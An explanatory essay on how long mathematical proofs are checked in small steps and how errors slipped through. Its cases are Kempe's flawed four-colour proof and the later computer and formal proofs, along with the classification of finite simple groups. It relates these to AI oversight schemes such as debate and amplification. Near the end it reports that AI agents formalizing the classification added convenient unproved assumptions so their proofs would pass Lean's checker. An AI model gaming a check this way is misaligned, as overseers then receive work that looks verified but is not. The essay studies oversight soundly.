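# Errors in long refereed mathematical proofs, and what they say about checking an argument in small steps

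## What it means to check a long proof in small steps

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement, called a theorem, from axioms and results already proved. Many proofs fit on a few pages, but some fill volumes. Frederick Almgren's preprint on surfaces of least area ran to 1,728 pages. The mathematician Thomas Hales, wondering whether he could rely on it in his own research, wrote that he would count himself very fortunate to work through it in a year. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) quote him in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, a study of how mathematicians come to trust results they have not checked.

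No reader can take in a long proof at once, so readers check it in pieces. Decomposed checking means judging the small parts of a large argument separately and accepting the whole if every part passes. Long refereed proofs are the oldest large-scale trial of this method. Mathematicians have checked them this way for generations and have still missed errors, often in proofs of theorems that turned out to be true. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have proposed supervising AI systems in a similar way, with people judging small pieces of work that is too large or too difficult for them to judge whole.

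### A proof as a tree

Long proofs have a few standard ingredients. Definitions fix what the words mean. Lemmas are intermediate statements with proofs of their own. A division into cases replaces one claim with several narrower ones, and a citation brings in a result that somebody else has proved. The smallest unit is the step, a single inference that a competent reader can judge without redoing the whole proof. A small theorem about whole numbers is enough to show how the parts hang together:

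```
Theorem: n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n
├── Lemma 1: n³ − n = (n − 1) × n × (n + 1)
│     └── multiply out the right-hand side
├── Lemma 2: this product is divisible by 2
│     ├── case n even: 2 divides n
│     └── case n odd: 2 divides n − 1
├── Lemma 3: this product is divisible by 3
│     ├── case n leaves remainder 0 on division by 3: 3 divides n
│     ├── case n leaves remainder 1: 3 divides n − 1
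│     └── case n leaves remainder 2: 3 divides n + 1
└── Cited result: a number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible
      by 6, because 2 and 3 have no common factor
```

Anyone who knows school algebra can check each of the seven lines at the ends of the branches on its own. A reader also has to check that the branches together prove the statement above them. The two cases under Lemma 2 are enough because every whole number is even or odd. If one of the three cases under Lemma 3 were missing, every remaining line would be true, but the lemma would still lack a proof. A careful reader therefore lists each inference from the branches to the statement above them as another small step to check.

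Research proofs have the same structure on a larger scale. The Kepler conjecture states that no packing of equal balls in space is denser than the cannonball pyramid. Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998, and *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales 2022) outlines it. The first part divides space into cells, which reduces the problem to one ball and its immediate neighbours. The next part encodes the neighbours as a planar graph, a network that can be drawn without crossing lines, and lists the properties that the graph of any counterexample must have. A computer then finds all graphs with those properties, and the rest of the proof eliminates them one at a time. When Hales organised a team to rebuild the proof for checking by computer, the definitions and lemma statements served as the specification. Groups in Munich, Hanoi and Pittsburgh could work on separate parts,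 and a proof of a lemma advanced the project no matter who produced it.

A printed proof does not contain the whole argument. Many mathematicians use published theorems without checking their proofs, so the correctness of a new result depends, as Geist and colleagues point out, on the refereeing of the papers it cites, of the papers those cite, and so on. Authors also leave out many of the smallest steps. Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, explains that a proof with every detail on the page would be too long for other mathematicians to absorb, so authors write "it is easy to see that" and count on a reader with the same training. He repeats an old joke in which a professor has to think for twenty minutes to confirm to a student that a fact just presented as obvious really is obvious.

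### What a referee is asked to do

A referee is an expert whom a journal asks to judge a paper before publication. Referees traditionally judge whether the result is new, correct and surprising. Editors at the most prestigious journals often split this work, first collecting quick opinions on a paper's importance and then looking for someone to check the proof.

Under the International Mathematical Union's *Best Current Practices for Mathematics Journals* (2021), a referee's first obligation is to the editors, as an expert adviser, followed by the mathematical public and then the authors. Editors normally want the referee's opinion on correctness, but ultimate responsibility for it stays with the authors. The Mathematical Association of America's referee guide divides responsibility the same way and adds that referees are not "boards of certification". The American Mathematical Society asks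 the referee to be "reasonably convinced" that the paper is accurate. One journal editor whom Greiffenhagen interviewed said that correctness is "100% the responsibility of the author" and 85% that of the referee.

Acceptance by a journal therefore means that an editor, on expert advice, thinks the paper worth publishing and probably right. Because referees sometimes make mistakes, the International Mathematical Union recommends at least three reports, but editors usually ask for only one, since a second would repeat so much labour. Readers of the journal cannot tell how closely the referee has read the paper. For the editors in Greiffenhagen's study, publication was often only the first stage of acceptance by mathematicians. A theorem gains its standing as other mathematicians use it and it holds up.

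### Gaps, false steps and false theorems

A gap is a place where a proof omits an argument it needs, whether or not the unsupported claim is true. Suppose an author proves that n³ − n is divisible by 2 and by 3, then writes "hence it is divisible by 6". The conclusion is true, but the author has omitted the reason, which is that 2 and 3 have no common factor greater than 1. Without that condition, a number divisible by two others need not be divisible by their product. For example, 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by 24.

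A false step is an inference or intermediate claim that is wrong as stated. Suppose the author tries to fill the gap with the general rule that a number divisible by a and by b is always divisible by a × b. This rule is false, because 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by 24. The theorem about n³ − n is still true, and the author can keep most of the proof by restricting the rule to numbers a and b with no common factor other than 1. A repair is a correction like this one, which restores the proof of the same theorem.

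A proof of a false theorem cannot be repaired. For example, n³ − n is divisible by 2 and by 6 for every n, and applying the bad rule again gives the conclusion that it is always divisible by 12. This is false, because n³ − n equals 6 when n = 2. The same false step could be repaired in the first proof but led to a false theorem in the second, so finding a false step does not by itself settle whether the theorem is true.

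Omissions are harder to classify. Drawing on interviews about refereeing, Andersen (2020) observes in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs* that mathematicians often leave gaps on purpose. The philosopher Don Fallis, whose distinction Geist and colleagues take up, separates details that an author checked and then left out for brevity from inferences that the author never tried to verify directly, though the two can look identical on the page.

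### Formal proofs

A formal proof is written in a logical language in which a mechanical rule can check every inference. In *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales, Harrison and colleagues describe such a proof as one that goes all the way back to the axioms and skips no step, however obvious. There are so many inferences that a computer has to check them. A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs; examples are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. It contains axioms, rules of inference and a library of theorems, and its kernel, a small core program, accepts or rejects each inference. Formalization, the work of turning a written proof into a formal one, begins with supplying everything the text left to the reader. People must still check that the formal statement, meaning the theorem and definitions in the software's language, matches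 the theorem they intended to prove.

In *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*, Hamami finds that this standard does not work well as a definition of a gap. If a gap is any inference for which nobody has written out a formal derivation, almost every ordinary proof is full of gaps. If it is an inference for which no formal derivation exists, then a proof could go straight from the axioms to the prime number theorem without a gap, since a formal derivation of that theorem exists. A compromise is to call an inference a gap if experts could not routinely supply the derivation, but experience with proof assistants suggests that this work is almost never routine. In practice, then, whether a proof has a gap depends on what its expert readers can fill in, and experts can differ about that.

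### Small judgments in AI oversight

People train AI systems partly by telling them which outputs are good, which is difficult when people cannot tell. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples of tasks "beyond human scale". One proposed answer, which connects this problem to refereeing, is to break such work up with a suitable procedure, so that nobody has to judge it whole and people need to be trustworthy only on small, easy, local judgments.

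One of the two central procedures is iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed. A person splits a hard question into subquestions, copies of an AI system answer them, and the person combines the answers. The system then learns to produce the combined answer directly, which makes its copies more useful in the next round.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method called debate, in which two AI systems take turns arguing before a human judge and attacking each other's claims until the dispute rests on one point that the judge can settle. Training rewards the system that the judge declares the winner, in the hope that honesty becomes the best strategy.

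Debate can require little checking because it follows only one path down the tree. For a long calculation without random elements, one debater states the results at the halfway mark and at the end, the opponent says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on the disputed half. About twenty rounds reduce a million steps to one. Irving and colleagues apply the idea to a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never seen. One debater claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, the other defends the lemma from an earlier theorem and a definition, and they continue until they reach an inference whose logical form the judge can check without knowing the terms. The debater who claimed the mistake cannot switch to another, having said that this one was the first. Irving and colleagues expected the example to make readers uneasy, and they called it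 an empirical question whether people judge well enough for the scheme to work.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later made this promise more exact by proving that, under certain assumptions, a fixed number of human judgments is enough to verify a computation of any length. In the paper's example, a human rater would see only a few sentences of a long legal contract. One of the assumptions is that careful people could have checked the entire chain of reasoning, given enough time. *Debate update*, a post on the progress of this research, describes the earlier hope that debaters could show that a huge argument tree can be trusted by visiting small parts of it. That description fits a proof equally well, but the post also raises a doubt about the hope.

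### The argument from precedent

For Irving and colleagues the long proof was a thought experiment. But mathematicians have been dividing up and checking real ones for a long time, while the experiments of Christiano and colleagues used five toy problems and a fixed program in place of the person who does the splitting. Their paper is frank that these tests shed no light on whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. Somebody who wants evidence on that point may turn to mathematics and argue as follows:

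1. A long proof is a large argument divided into steps, each of which a competent reader can judge without redoing the whole.
2. If every step is right, including those that join the parts together, the theorem is true.
3. Mathematicians have checked long proofs in this way for generations, and the resulting literature is reliable enough to build on.
4. So people who can judge only small steps can together reach reliable verdicts on arguments too large for any one of them.
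5. Amplification and debate divide an AI system's work into pieces that are no harder to judge than the steps of a proof.
6. Therefore people can reliably oversee AI work that they could not judge whole, provided they can judge the small pieces.

Mathematics is a favourable place to test checking in small steps. Its claims are precise, and philosophers have called it an "epistemic exception", with knowledge more secure than that of other sciences. A paper contains, in principle, what a reader needs to verify it, whereas the reader of a laboratory report has to trust that the apparatus worked. Referees are experts, although one editor told Greiffenhagen that for some papers perhaps five people in the world can follow all the details. Most authors are honest, want their theorems to be true, and stand to lose their reputations over bad proofs. If checking in small steps runs into trouble under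 these conditions, that should worry anyone who plans to use it under worse ones. Success would be weaker evidence that it works for an AI system's output, which may lack some or all of these advantages.

The best-known cases of proof checking include the four-colour theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, the Kepler conjecture, Fermat's Last Theorem, Vladimir Voevodsky's errors and the claimed proof of the abc conjecture. These cases can show how step-by-step checking fails, but they are a poor sample for estimating how often it fails. People retell some of them because something went wrong, which makes failure look common. Important papers also get more scrutiny than ordinary ones, which has the opposite effect.

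## The four-colour theorem: steps that are valid alone and fail together

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions with a common border get different colours. Each region must be in one piece, and two regions that touch only at a corner may have the same colour. Francis Guthrie conjectured this in 1852. The first published proof, by the London barrister Alfred Kempe in 1879, was wrong. It relies on one small operation, an exchange of two colours, which is sound whenever it is used once. The error is in the hardest case, where Kempe used it twice.

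### Kempe's argument

Kempe removed regions from the map one at a time until the rest was easy to colour, then put them back in reverse order, colouring each as it returned. For this he needed a region with few neighbours. Suppose that exactly three borders meet at every corner, which one can always arrange by covering each corner with a small extra region. Euler's formula relates the number of corners N, borders E and regions F:

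N − E + F = 2

Each border has two ends and three borders meet at each corner, so 3N = 2E. Substituting this into the formula gives 2E = 6F − 12. Each border is a side of two regions, so the regions have 2E sides in total, or an average of 6 − 12/F each. This average is below six, so some region has at most five neighbours.

Call that region X, and suppose everything else already has a colour. If the neighbours of X use three colours or fewer, X can take one of the remaining colours. If they use all four, Kempe's method is to recolour part of the map to free a colour for X. Sipka, in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*, goes through the cases in modern terms.

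A red region and all the regions that can be reached from it by crossing only into red or green regions form a red–green chain, now known as a Kempe chain. Any other region that borders the chain must be blue or yellow, since otherwise it would belong to the chain. Exchanging red and green throughout the chain therefore cannot give two neighbours the same colour.

One such swap is enough when X has four neighbours. Suppose the neighbours, in order around X, are A (red), B (blue), C (green) and D (yellow). If the red–green chain from A does not reach C, swapping its colours turns A green and leaves red free for X. If it reaches C, the chain and X form a closed ring with B on one side and D on the other. The blue–yellow chain from B cannot cross that ring to reach D, so swapping its colours turns B yellow, leaves D yellow and frees blue for X.

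With five neighbours, one colour has to appear twice. The difficult arrangement is A (red), B (blue), C (yellow), D (green) and E (blue). If the red–yellow chain from A misses C, or the red–green chain from A misses D, one swap frees red as before. Otherwise both chains connect, and Kempe tried to free blue. Since both B and E are blue, he had to recolour both of them:

- The red–yellow chain from A to C separates B from D. A blue–green swap starting at B therefore turns B green without changing D.
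- The red–green chain from A to D separates E from C. A blue–yellow swap starting at E therefore turns E yellow without changing C.

Both statements are true. Kempe concluded that after the two swaps "B becomes green and E yellow, A, C, and D remaining unchanged", which would leave blue for X.

### Two swaps on a map of nine regions

A map with X and eight other regions is enough to show the mistake. X borders A, B, C, D and E, and the table gives all the other borders. The last two columns show the colours after the swap at B, and then after a further swap at E.

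| Region | Borders, apart from X | Start | After swap at B | After swap at E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, E, P, Q | red | red | red |
| B | A, C, Q | blue | green | green |
| C | B, D, Q, S | yellow | yellow | blue |
| D | C, E, P, S | green | green | green |
| E | A, D, P | blue | blue | yellow |
| P | A, D, E, Q, S | yellow | yellow | blue |
| Q | A, B, C, P, S | green | blue | yellow |
| S | C, D, P, Q | red | red | red |

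At the start, the red–yellow chain A–P–S–C and the red–green chain A–Q–S–D both exist, so this is Kempe's difficult case. The blue–green chain from B contains only B and Q, and the blue–yellow chain from E contains only E and P. Swapping the colours on either of these two chains alone would be harmless.

But Q is part of the red–green barrier that separates E from C. The swap at B turns Q blue and opens the barrier. The blue–yellow chain from E now runs E–P–Q–C, and swapping it turns C blue. The five neighbours of X end up red, green, blue, green and yellow, so no colour is left for X. Starting with E does not help, because that swap turns P blue and opens the other barrier, and the swap at B then changes D. Doing both swaps at once on the original chains does not help either, because P and Q share a border and would both become blue.

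Four colours are still enough for this map. Starting from the original colours, changing S to blue, then A to yellow and P to red, frees red for X. The example refutes Kempe's method but does not disprove the theorem.

Somebody who checked the swaps at B and E separately would be right to approve both. Kempe's error was to infer that, because each swap is safe on the original map, he could perform both. To catch this error, a checker has to ask whether the reason for the second swap still holds after the first. When a proof is divided into lemmas and different people check them, it can easily happen that nobody asks that question.

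### Eleven years in print

Several capable mathematicians helped Kempe publish his paper. Cayley had revived interest in the problem at the London Mathematical Society in June 1878, and *The four colour theorem*, on the online history of mathematics MacTutor, reports that he suggested Kempe send the proof to the new *American Journal of Mathematics*. The journal's founder, James Joseph Sylvester, commissioned the paper, according to MacTutor's *Kempe, Sir Alfred Bray*. The mathematician William Story read it before publication and made some simplifications. His reading is the closest thing to a referee's report in this history, but he missed the false step.

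Kempe himself later published two simplified versions of the proof that corrected minor errors but kept the fatal one, according to *Supplement. The Four-Color Theorem*, a set of lecture notes from East Tennessee State University. Evidently, someone can reread an argument closely enough to improve it without testing how its parts combine.

Sipka points to the way Kempe wrote. The paper is nearly all prose, most of its sixteen diagrams only illustrate definitions, and none shows the argument applied to a complicated map. A reader who tried a few maps might also have missed the problem, because the method often works. Gethner, Kallichanda and colleagues (2009), in *How false is Kempe's proof of the Four Color Theorem?*, turned the method into a computer procedure and tested it on maps drawn as networks, with a point for each region and a line for each shared border. The procedure never fails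 with eight points or fewer. One of their test cases, the Fritsch graph, is the nine-region map in the table. Five groups wrote separate programs and ran the procedure on this graph for all 362,880 orderings of its points. Four groups found failure rates of about 14 per cent and the other found 3.6 per cent, a disagreement the paper attributes to differences in the programs and the calculations. For some colourings of this graph, one order of the two swaps succeeds and the other fails.

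Percy Heawood found the error in 1890 by constructing a map on which the method fails. In Heawood's map, too, the two chains touch, so each swap "prevents the other from being of any avail". Kempe tried to repair the proof but could not. Charles Jean de la Vallée Poussin found the same flaw independently in 1896.

Peter Guthrie Tait published another incorrect proof of the theorem in 1880, and it stood for just as long, until Julius Petersen pointed out a gap in 1891, as Robin Thomas recounts in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*. Two cases are too few to give a rate, but they show that even a short incorrect proof of a famous statement could stand for a decade.

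Heawood used Kempe's chains to prove that five colours are enough, according to ETSU's *The Five-Colour Theorem*, although Thomas credits Kempe with this theorem. The proof works because, with the extra colour, each case needs only one swap, so no earlier recolouring can have opened a barrier. X causes trouble only if it has five neighbours with five different colours, numbered 1 to 5 in order around it. If the chain of colours 1 and 3 from the first neighbour doesn't reach the third, swapping the colours in that chain frees colour 1 for X. If the chain does reach the third, it separates the second neighbour from the fourth, so swapping the chain of colours 2 and 4 from the second neighbour frees colour 2 for X.

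### Appel and Haken: the computer's part and the human part

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1976 and published it in two papers in 1977, the second written with John Koch. They used a computer for part of the proof, as Hales and Ferguson later did for the Kepler conjecture.

The outline is still Kempe's. Suppose the theorem is false, and take a counterexample with as few regions as possible. A list of small pieces of map, called configurations, is unavoidable if every smallest counterexample must contain at least one of them. A configuration is reducible if no smallest counterexample can contain it, because a four-colouring of some smaller map would yield a four-colouring of the whole map. If every configuration on an unavoidable list is reducible, there is no smallest counterexample, so the theorem is true.

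In these terms, Kempe's unavoidable list had four entries, a region with two, three, four or five neighbours. He failed to show that the region with five neighbours was reducible. Appel and Haken replaced it with larger configurations, which gave them a list of 1,476.

Their computer checked reducibility. Each configuration is surrounded by a ring of up to fourteen regions, and Thomas puts the number of colourings to consider for a ring of fourteen at almost 200,000. When a colouring of the ring does not extend inwards, the computer looks for swaps outside the configuration that lead to one that does. This is Kempe's idea, with a check that he left out. In the version that the computer scientist Georges Gonthier describes in *Formal Proof*, the program considers every way in which the chains might connect, and after a swap it does this again for the new colouring, without assuming that a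 barrier from before the swap is still there.

Appel and Haken checked by hand that the list was unavoidable, using a method called discharging that Heinrich Heesch had developed. They gave each region a charge of 6 minus its number of sides. By the count above, these charges add up to 12. They then moved charge between regions according to 487 fixed rules. The total remains 12, so at least one region must end with a positive charge, and they had to show that every such region has a configuration from the list nearby. The resulting analysis had about 10,000 cases, according to Gonthier's *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*.

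The "several small errors" that Gonthier mentions were in the manual case analysis, though critics worried about the computer, since programs often contain mistakes and nobody could repeat the calculation by hand. Few people were in a position to find them. In a 1986 article that Thomas quotes, Appel and Haken wrote that a reader faced 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 more pages with almost 2,500 diagrams, and 400 pages on microfiche with thousands of checks of claims in 24 lemmas, and that "few mathematicians have read them in any detail". The most thorough check that Thomas knew of was a master's thesis by a student named Schmidt, who verified about 40 per cent of the first part in the one year allowed.

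Appel and Haken discussed the errors and their correction in that article, and again in a 1989 book with an expanded version of the proof. Unlike Kempe, they could repair the errors readers found. Gonthier credits the book and the next proof with settling most doubts about the theorem. But in 1998 Thomas still knew of no independent check of the entire hand-checked part. Dividing the work into thousands of small verifications had made each one manageable, but too few people were willing to do them all.

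### What later proofs removed from the list of things to trust

Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Thomas set out to verify the Appel–Haken proof, but soon gave up and constructed their own. Their proof, published in 1997, follows the same outline and uses 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. The largest change was in the proof of unavoidability, where a program checked the long case analysis that people had done by hand. The team wrote this analysis in about 13,000 lines of a formal language. A person could in theory check each line, but Thomas admits that he and his coauthors lacked the persistence to check them all.

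This meant readers no longer had to trust the large manual case analysis, though they still had to trust the ordinary mathematical argument, the programs, and the compilers and hardware that ran them. Thomas considers a consistent computer error far less likely than a human slip over the same number of cases. His argument is persuasive for hardware faults, which would have to recur identically on different machines, but weaker for programming mistakes because, as Gonthier notes, running the same faulty code again repeats the fault. Independent programs are better evidence. Two of Thomas's students each reproduced one of the two computer parts, and Gašper Fijavž, a student of Bojan Mohar, confirmed both with separate programs.

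Gonthier began in 2000 with a narrower aim, a formal proof that part of the 1997 code was correct. He succeeded, but this left open whether the specification, the statement of what the code was supposed to establish, was right. To settle that, he formalized the whole theorem in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, and finished in 2005. Benjamin Werner contributed to the reducibility part. Coq checked the mathematical argument, the programs, and the claim that the programs establish what the argument needs, so readers no longer had to verify any of these by hand.

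The graph theory was harder to formalize than the calculations. It took a few years, whereas the reducibility check took a few months of part-time work. Gonthier found that facts about cutting a map along a ring and gluing the pieces back together were much harder than expected to state and prove for the software, even though they look obvious in a picture. Kempe's mistake was also about how pieces of a map fit together.

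Gonthier's finished Coq proof runs to some 60,000 lines. By his count, a reader checking that it proves the four-colour theorem has to read only about 200 of them, which define maps, colourings and the real numbers. The reader must also trust the processor, the operating system, Coq and the compiler used to build Coq. None of these was made for the four-colour theorem, so their other users test them all the time.

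## The classification of finite simple groups: a missing part and a false claim

While Appel and Haken wrote their proof together and both knew how its parts fitted, the classification of finite simple groups had about a hundred authors, who published the proof over several decades in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages. When Daniel Gorenstein, who had planned much of the work, announced in 1983 that it was complete, one large part existed only as an unfinished manuscript. Other mathematicians did not prove that part until 2004. Although the theorem is true, another part of the proof, published in 1986, contained a false claim that stood until AI agents translated the whole proof into the proof assistant Lean in October 2026.

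### Groups, simple groups and the theorem

A group is a collection of reversible operations in which doing any two, one after the other, gives another operation in the collection. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), in which the company Axiom describes its Lean translation, uses the rotations of a cube as an example. Any of the six faces can end up on top, in any of four orientations, so 24 rotations leave the cube looking as it did before. The operations are called the elements of the group, and the number of elements is called its order.

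Mathematicians can break many groups down into smaller ones. The six rotations of a regular hexagon, for example, break down into a group of order 2 and a group of order 3, much as 6 factors into 2 × 3. Breaking down a group G requires a normal subgroup, which is a group N inside G such that doing any operation in G, then one in N, then undoing the first always gives an operation in N. A simple group has no normal subgroups except itself and the identity, the operation that changes nothing, so it cannot be broken down further. Every way of fully breaking down a finite group ends with the same simple groups.

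The classification theorem states that every finite simple group is on this list:

- the cyclic groups of prime order, such as the five rotations of a regular pentagon;
- the alternating groups on at least five objects, which consist of the rearrangements of a row of cards that take an even number of exchanges of two cards;
- sixteen infinite families of groups of Lie type, most easily pictured as groups of matrices over finite number systems;
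- 26 sporadic groups, which belong to none of these families.

PSL₂(7) is a small group of Lie type that will matter later. Its elements are 2 × 2 matrices with determinant 1 whose entries are the numbers 0 to 6, with a matrix and its negative counted as the same element. Arithmetic is modulo 7, so 5 + 4 = 2. The group is simple and has order 168.

Much of the difficulty lies in proving that the list is complete. A long period without discoveries did not mean the search was over. Émile Mathieu found the first five sporadic groups in the 1860s and 1870s, and almost a century passed before Zvonimir Janko found another in 1965. More followed, up to the Monster, a group with about 8 × 10⁵³ elements that Robert Griess constructed in 1980.

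### How the authors divided the work

The main strategy goes back to a 1954 address by Richard Brauer, who proposed identifying a simple group from the centralizer of one of its involutions. An involution is an element, other than the identity, that undoes itself when repeated, as exchanging two cards does. The centralizer of an involution t is the set of all elements that commute with t, meaning that doing them before or after t gives the same result. The centralizer is smaller than the whole group and usually easier to understand.

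The method needs an involution to start from. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in a 255-page paper that every finite simple group of odd order is cyclic. All the others therefore have even order, and every group of even order contains an involution. In 1972 Gorenstein set out a programme of sixteen steps for the rest, according to 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Lean translation. In much simplified form, the proof divides like this:

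```
Finite simple group G
├── odd order: G is cyclic (Feit and Thompson, 1963)
└── even order: G has order 2, or contains involutions to study
      ├── groups with very few commuting involutions
      ├── centralizers like those in matrix groups over fields
      │   of odd order
      │     └── relies on the Unbalanced Group Theorem
      └── centralizers like those in matrix groups over fields
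          of even order
            ├── quasithin groups: no complete proof until 2004
            └── larger groups
```

A specialist could work on one branch for years while taking the others on trust. As a result, according to Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *FORMATHEORIA*, mathematicians writing at different times and for different purposes used different definitions and conventions, and they often left it unclear which earlier results they depended on. In a 2004 article partly reproduced in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, the group theorist Michael Aschbacher wrote that the proofs of some "well-known" results were scattered across the literature and that others did not appear in it at all.

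Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began a second-generation proof soon after the announcement, partly to simplify the argument and partly to write it down carefully in one place. The series presenting this proof is still unfinished and has also needed corrections. *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues, last updated in 2022) names eighteen people who had reported errors, including Thompson.

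### The quasithin case

Quasithin groups belong to the branch that resembles matrix groups over fields of even order. A 2-local subgroup of G consists of all the elements of G that preserve, in the sense used above for normal subgroups, a given subgroup whose order is 2, 4, 8 or a higher power of 2. A group is quasithin if none of its 2-local subgroups contains three independent commuting elements of the same odd prime order. These are roughly the small groups of the branch. They were hard to classify because the methods for the larger groups depend on such triples.

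Around 1980 Geoffrey Mason announced that he had classified the quasithin groups. His typescript ran to about 800 pages, but he never finished or published it. Gorenstein counted the case as done, and the 1983 announcement that the full classification was complete depended on this.

Experts recognised the problem slowly, and for a while they disagreed about whether to call it a gap. Jean-Pierre Serre, in an interview after receiving the Abel Prize in 2003, recalled arguing about it with group theorists for years. They would tell him that it was not a gap, only something nobody had written up yet, and that an incomplete 800-page manuscript existed, but Serre could not see the difference. Aschbacher admitted in a 2005 essay on highly complex proofs that ten years earlier he had often called the classification a theorem while knowing that, formally, it was not one. By then, he wrote, experts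 had realised that a significant part of the proof had never been fully worked out.

Aschbacher and Stephen Smith spent seven years on their own proof. They published it in 2004 in two volumes totaling 1,221 pages, and it added no new group to the list.

This was a missing case, in the terms used for the small theorem about n³ − n. No referee can fairly be blamed for it, since Mason's typescript never went through a journal. Papers were checked one at a time, and nobody was responsible for confirming that a paper existed for every part of the proof.

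Meanwhile, mathematicians were using the theorem. In the article that MacTutor reproduces, Aschbacher wrote that they had treated the groups as classified since about 1980, and that hardly any major problem in finite group theory from before that year was still open. If the quasithin case had produced an unknown simple group, mathematicians would have had to recheck many of the solutions to those problems.

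### Smaller omissions, and one that changed a theorem

Other gaps came to light over the same twenty years, and Aschbacher reported that mathematicians closed most of them quickly. Koichiro Harada and Solomon closed another in 2008. It concerned simple groups in which the centralizer of an involution contains a certain enlarged version, or cover, of M₂₂, one of Mathieu's sporadic groups. The proof had omitted this case because it relied on a wrong value for the Schur multiplier of M₂₂, a number that limits how large the group's covers can be. The first published value was 3 and a correction gave 6, but in 1979 Pierre Mazet showed that it is 12. Anyone who checked the list of cases using the wrong value would have found it complete.

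In that case the list of simple groups stayed the same, but an earlier error by Thompson had made a theorem false. Thompson had set out to list the simple groups whose local subgroups are all solvable. A local subgroup is defined like a 2-local one, but with powers of any prime allowed, and a group is solvable if it breaks down entirely into cyclic groups of prime order. In the last paper of the series, *Nonsolvable Finite Groups All of Whose Local Subgroups Are Solvable, VI*, Thompson (1974) admitted that "earlier work on this case was faulty, as I missed the group ²F₄(2)" and its simple subgroup of index 2, which contains half its elements. Thompson had to add an entry to the main theorem.

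So Thompson's omission made a stated theorem false, while Mason's omission and the one in the M₂₂ case did not. Nobody can reliably tell whether an omitted case makes a theorem false until someone works through it. The experts expected no new quasithin group, which gave them good reason to keep looking for a proof, but they still needed one.

### The odd-order theorem and FormaTheoria

Aschbacher did not think anyone could write such a long and complicated argument without mistakes. Software could at least check whether the written steps were correct, and the natural place to begin was the Feit–Thompson theorem, on which the rest of the proof depends.

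Gonthier, who had formalized the four-colour theorem, led a team that finished a formal proof of the odd-order theorem in Rocq in 2012. Fifteen people worked on it over six years. The theorem itself took about 40,000 lines and the whole development about 150,000, because the team also had to build libraries of the algebra that group theorists take for granted. They worked mainly from two later books that present the proof systematically, so they did not have to reconstruct it from scattered articles. In July 2026 a separate project in Lean, *odd-order*, proved the theorem again. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026) attributes this second proof to Yawara Ishida.

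One month later Nie and colleagues, mainly at Tsinghua University, reported a much larger development. Using an AI-assisted workflow called FormaTheoria, they formalized the odd-order theorem again and continued through three further results to the Bender–Suzuki theorem, an important step towards the classification. This produced more than 994,000 lines of Lean in about seven months. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that the material came from fifteen books and papers totalling 1,037 pages. The Bender–Suzuki theorem depends on 30,298 formal definitions and statements, and the longest chain of dependence has 458 links. If human authors got one in a thousand of those definitions and statements wrong, there would be about thirty errors.

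Most of the defects the team found in its sources were much less serious than a missing case. 韩 mentions wrong symbols, wrong subscripts and misplaced factors, along with an omission that authors had repeated for years. An experienced reader corrects such slips without noticing them, since the intended meaning is usually obvious. Nie and colleagues also list missing conditions, incomplete arguments and incorrect statements among the defects such a workflow has to handle.

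They treat one problem separately because it can arise even when no individual source is wrong. Two authors may define the same object in different ways, or give two different objects the same name. Faithful Lean translations of both papers can then be correct but incompatible. Kempe's two colour swaps had a similar weakness, but in the classification the conflicting parts may be in papers written by different people ten years apart.

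Finding the cause of a failure also takes judgment. When a system cannot prove a translated lemma, the original may be wrong, the translation may be bad, a prerequisite may be missing, or the system may just not have found the proof. The workflow therefore passes doubtful cases to people.

### Twenty-four days in October

In November 2024, a contributor to Lean Zulip, a forum for users of the Lean proof assistant, wrote that it would be hopeless to have people formalize the classification because the proof is so long. They suggested it as a standard challenge for AI, since the arguments need much less machinery than those for Fermat's Last Theorem. Axiom met the challenge less than two years later.

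Its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and announced the result on October 26, 2026. They followed the first-generation proof from the original articles. The Lean proof has about 43.1 million lines, nearly 300 times as many as the Rocq proof of the odd-order theorem with its libraries. About 1.2 million of those lines came from the FormaTheoria team's project, according to 机器之心.

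The agents' work is itself an example of dividing a large argument into small pieces, and the division caused trouble twice. The people running the project first drew up a map with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks for the agents to claim. Some agents then proved their assigned statements by adding a convenient assumption. 机器之心 compares this to proving that a bridge can carry heavy lorries by assuming that its piers are strong enough. Lean correctly accepted these proofs because the conclusions followed from the assumptions. But nobody had proved the assumptions, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on them.

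The second problem appeared on October 13, when dozens of agents wrote code all day but the project completed only one task. The remaining theorems hid so many smaller problems that the agents could keep producing valid proofs without visible progress toward what the project needed. Axiom responded by cutting the work into smaller tasks. This was evidently not enough by itself, since Axiom also required agents to explain how their small proofs would combine to give the required conclusion.

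The finished proof has no placeholders for missing arguments and assumes only Lean's standard axioms. Lean's kernel has checked every inference, but people still have to judge whether the formal definitions describe the intended groups. Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* reported in November that independent experts were satisfied with Axiom's formalizations.

### Unbalanced groups

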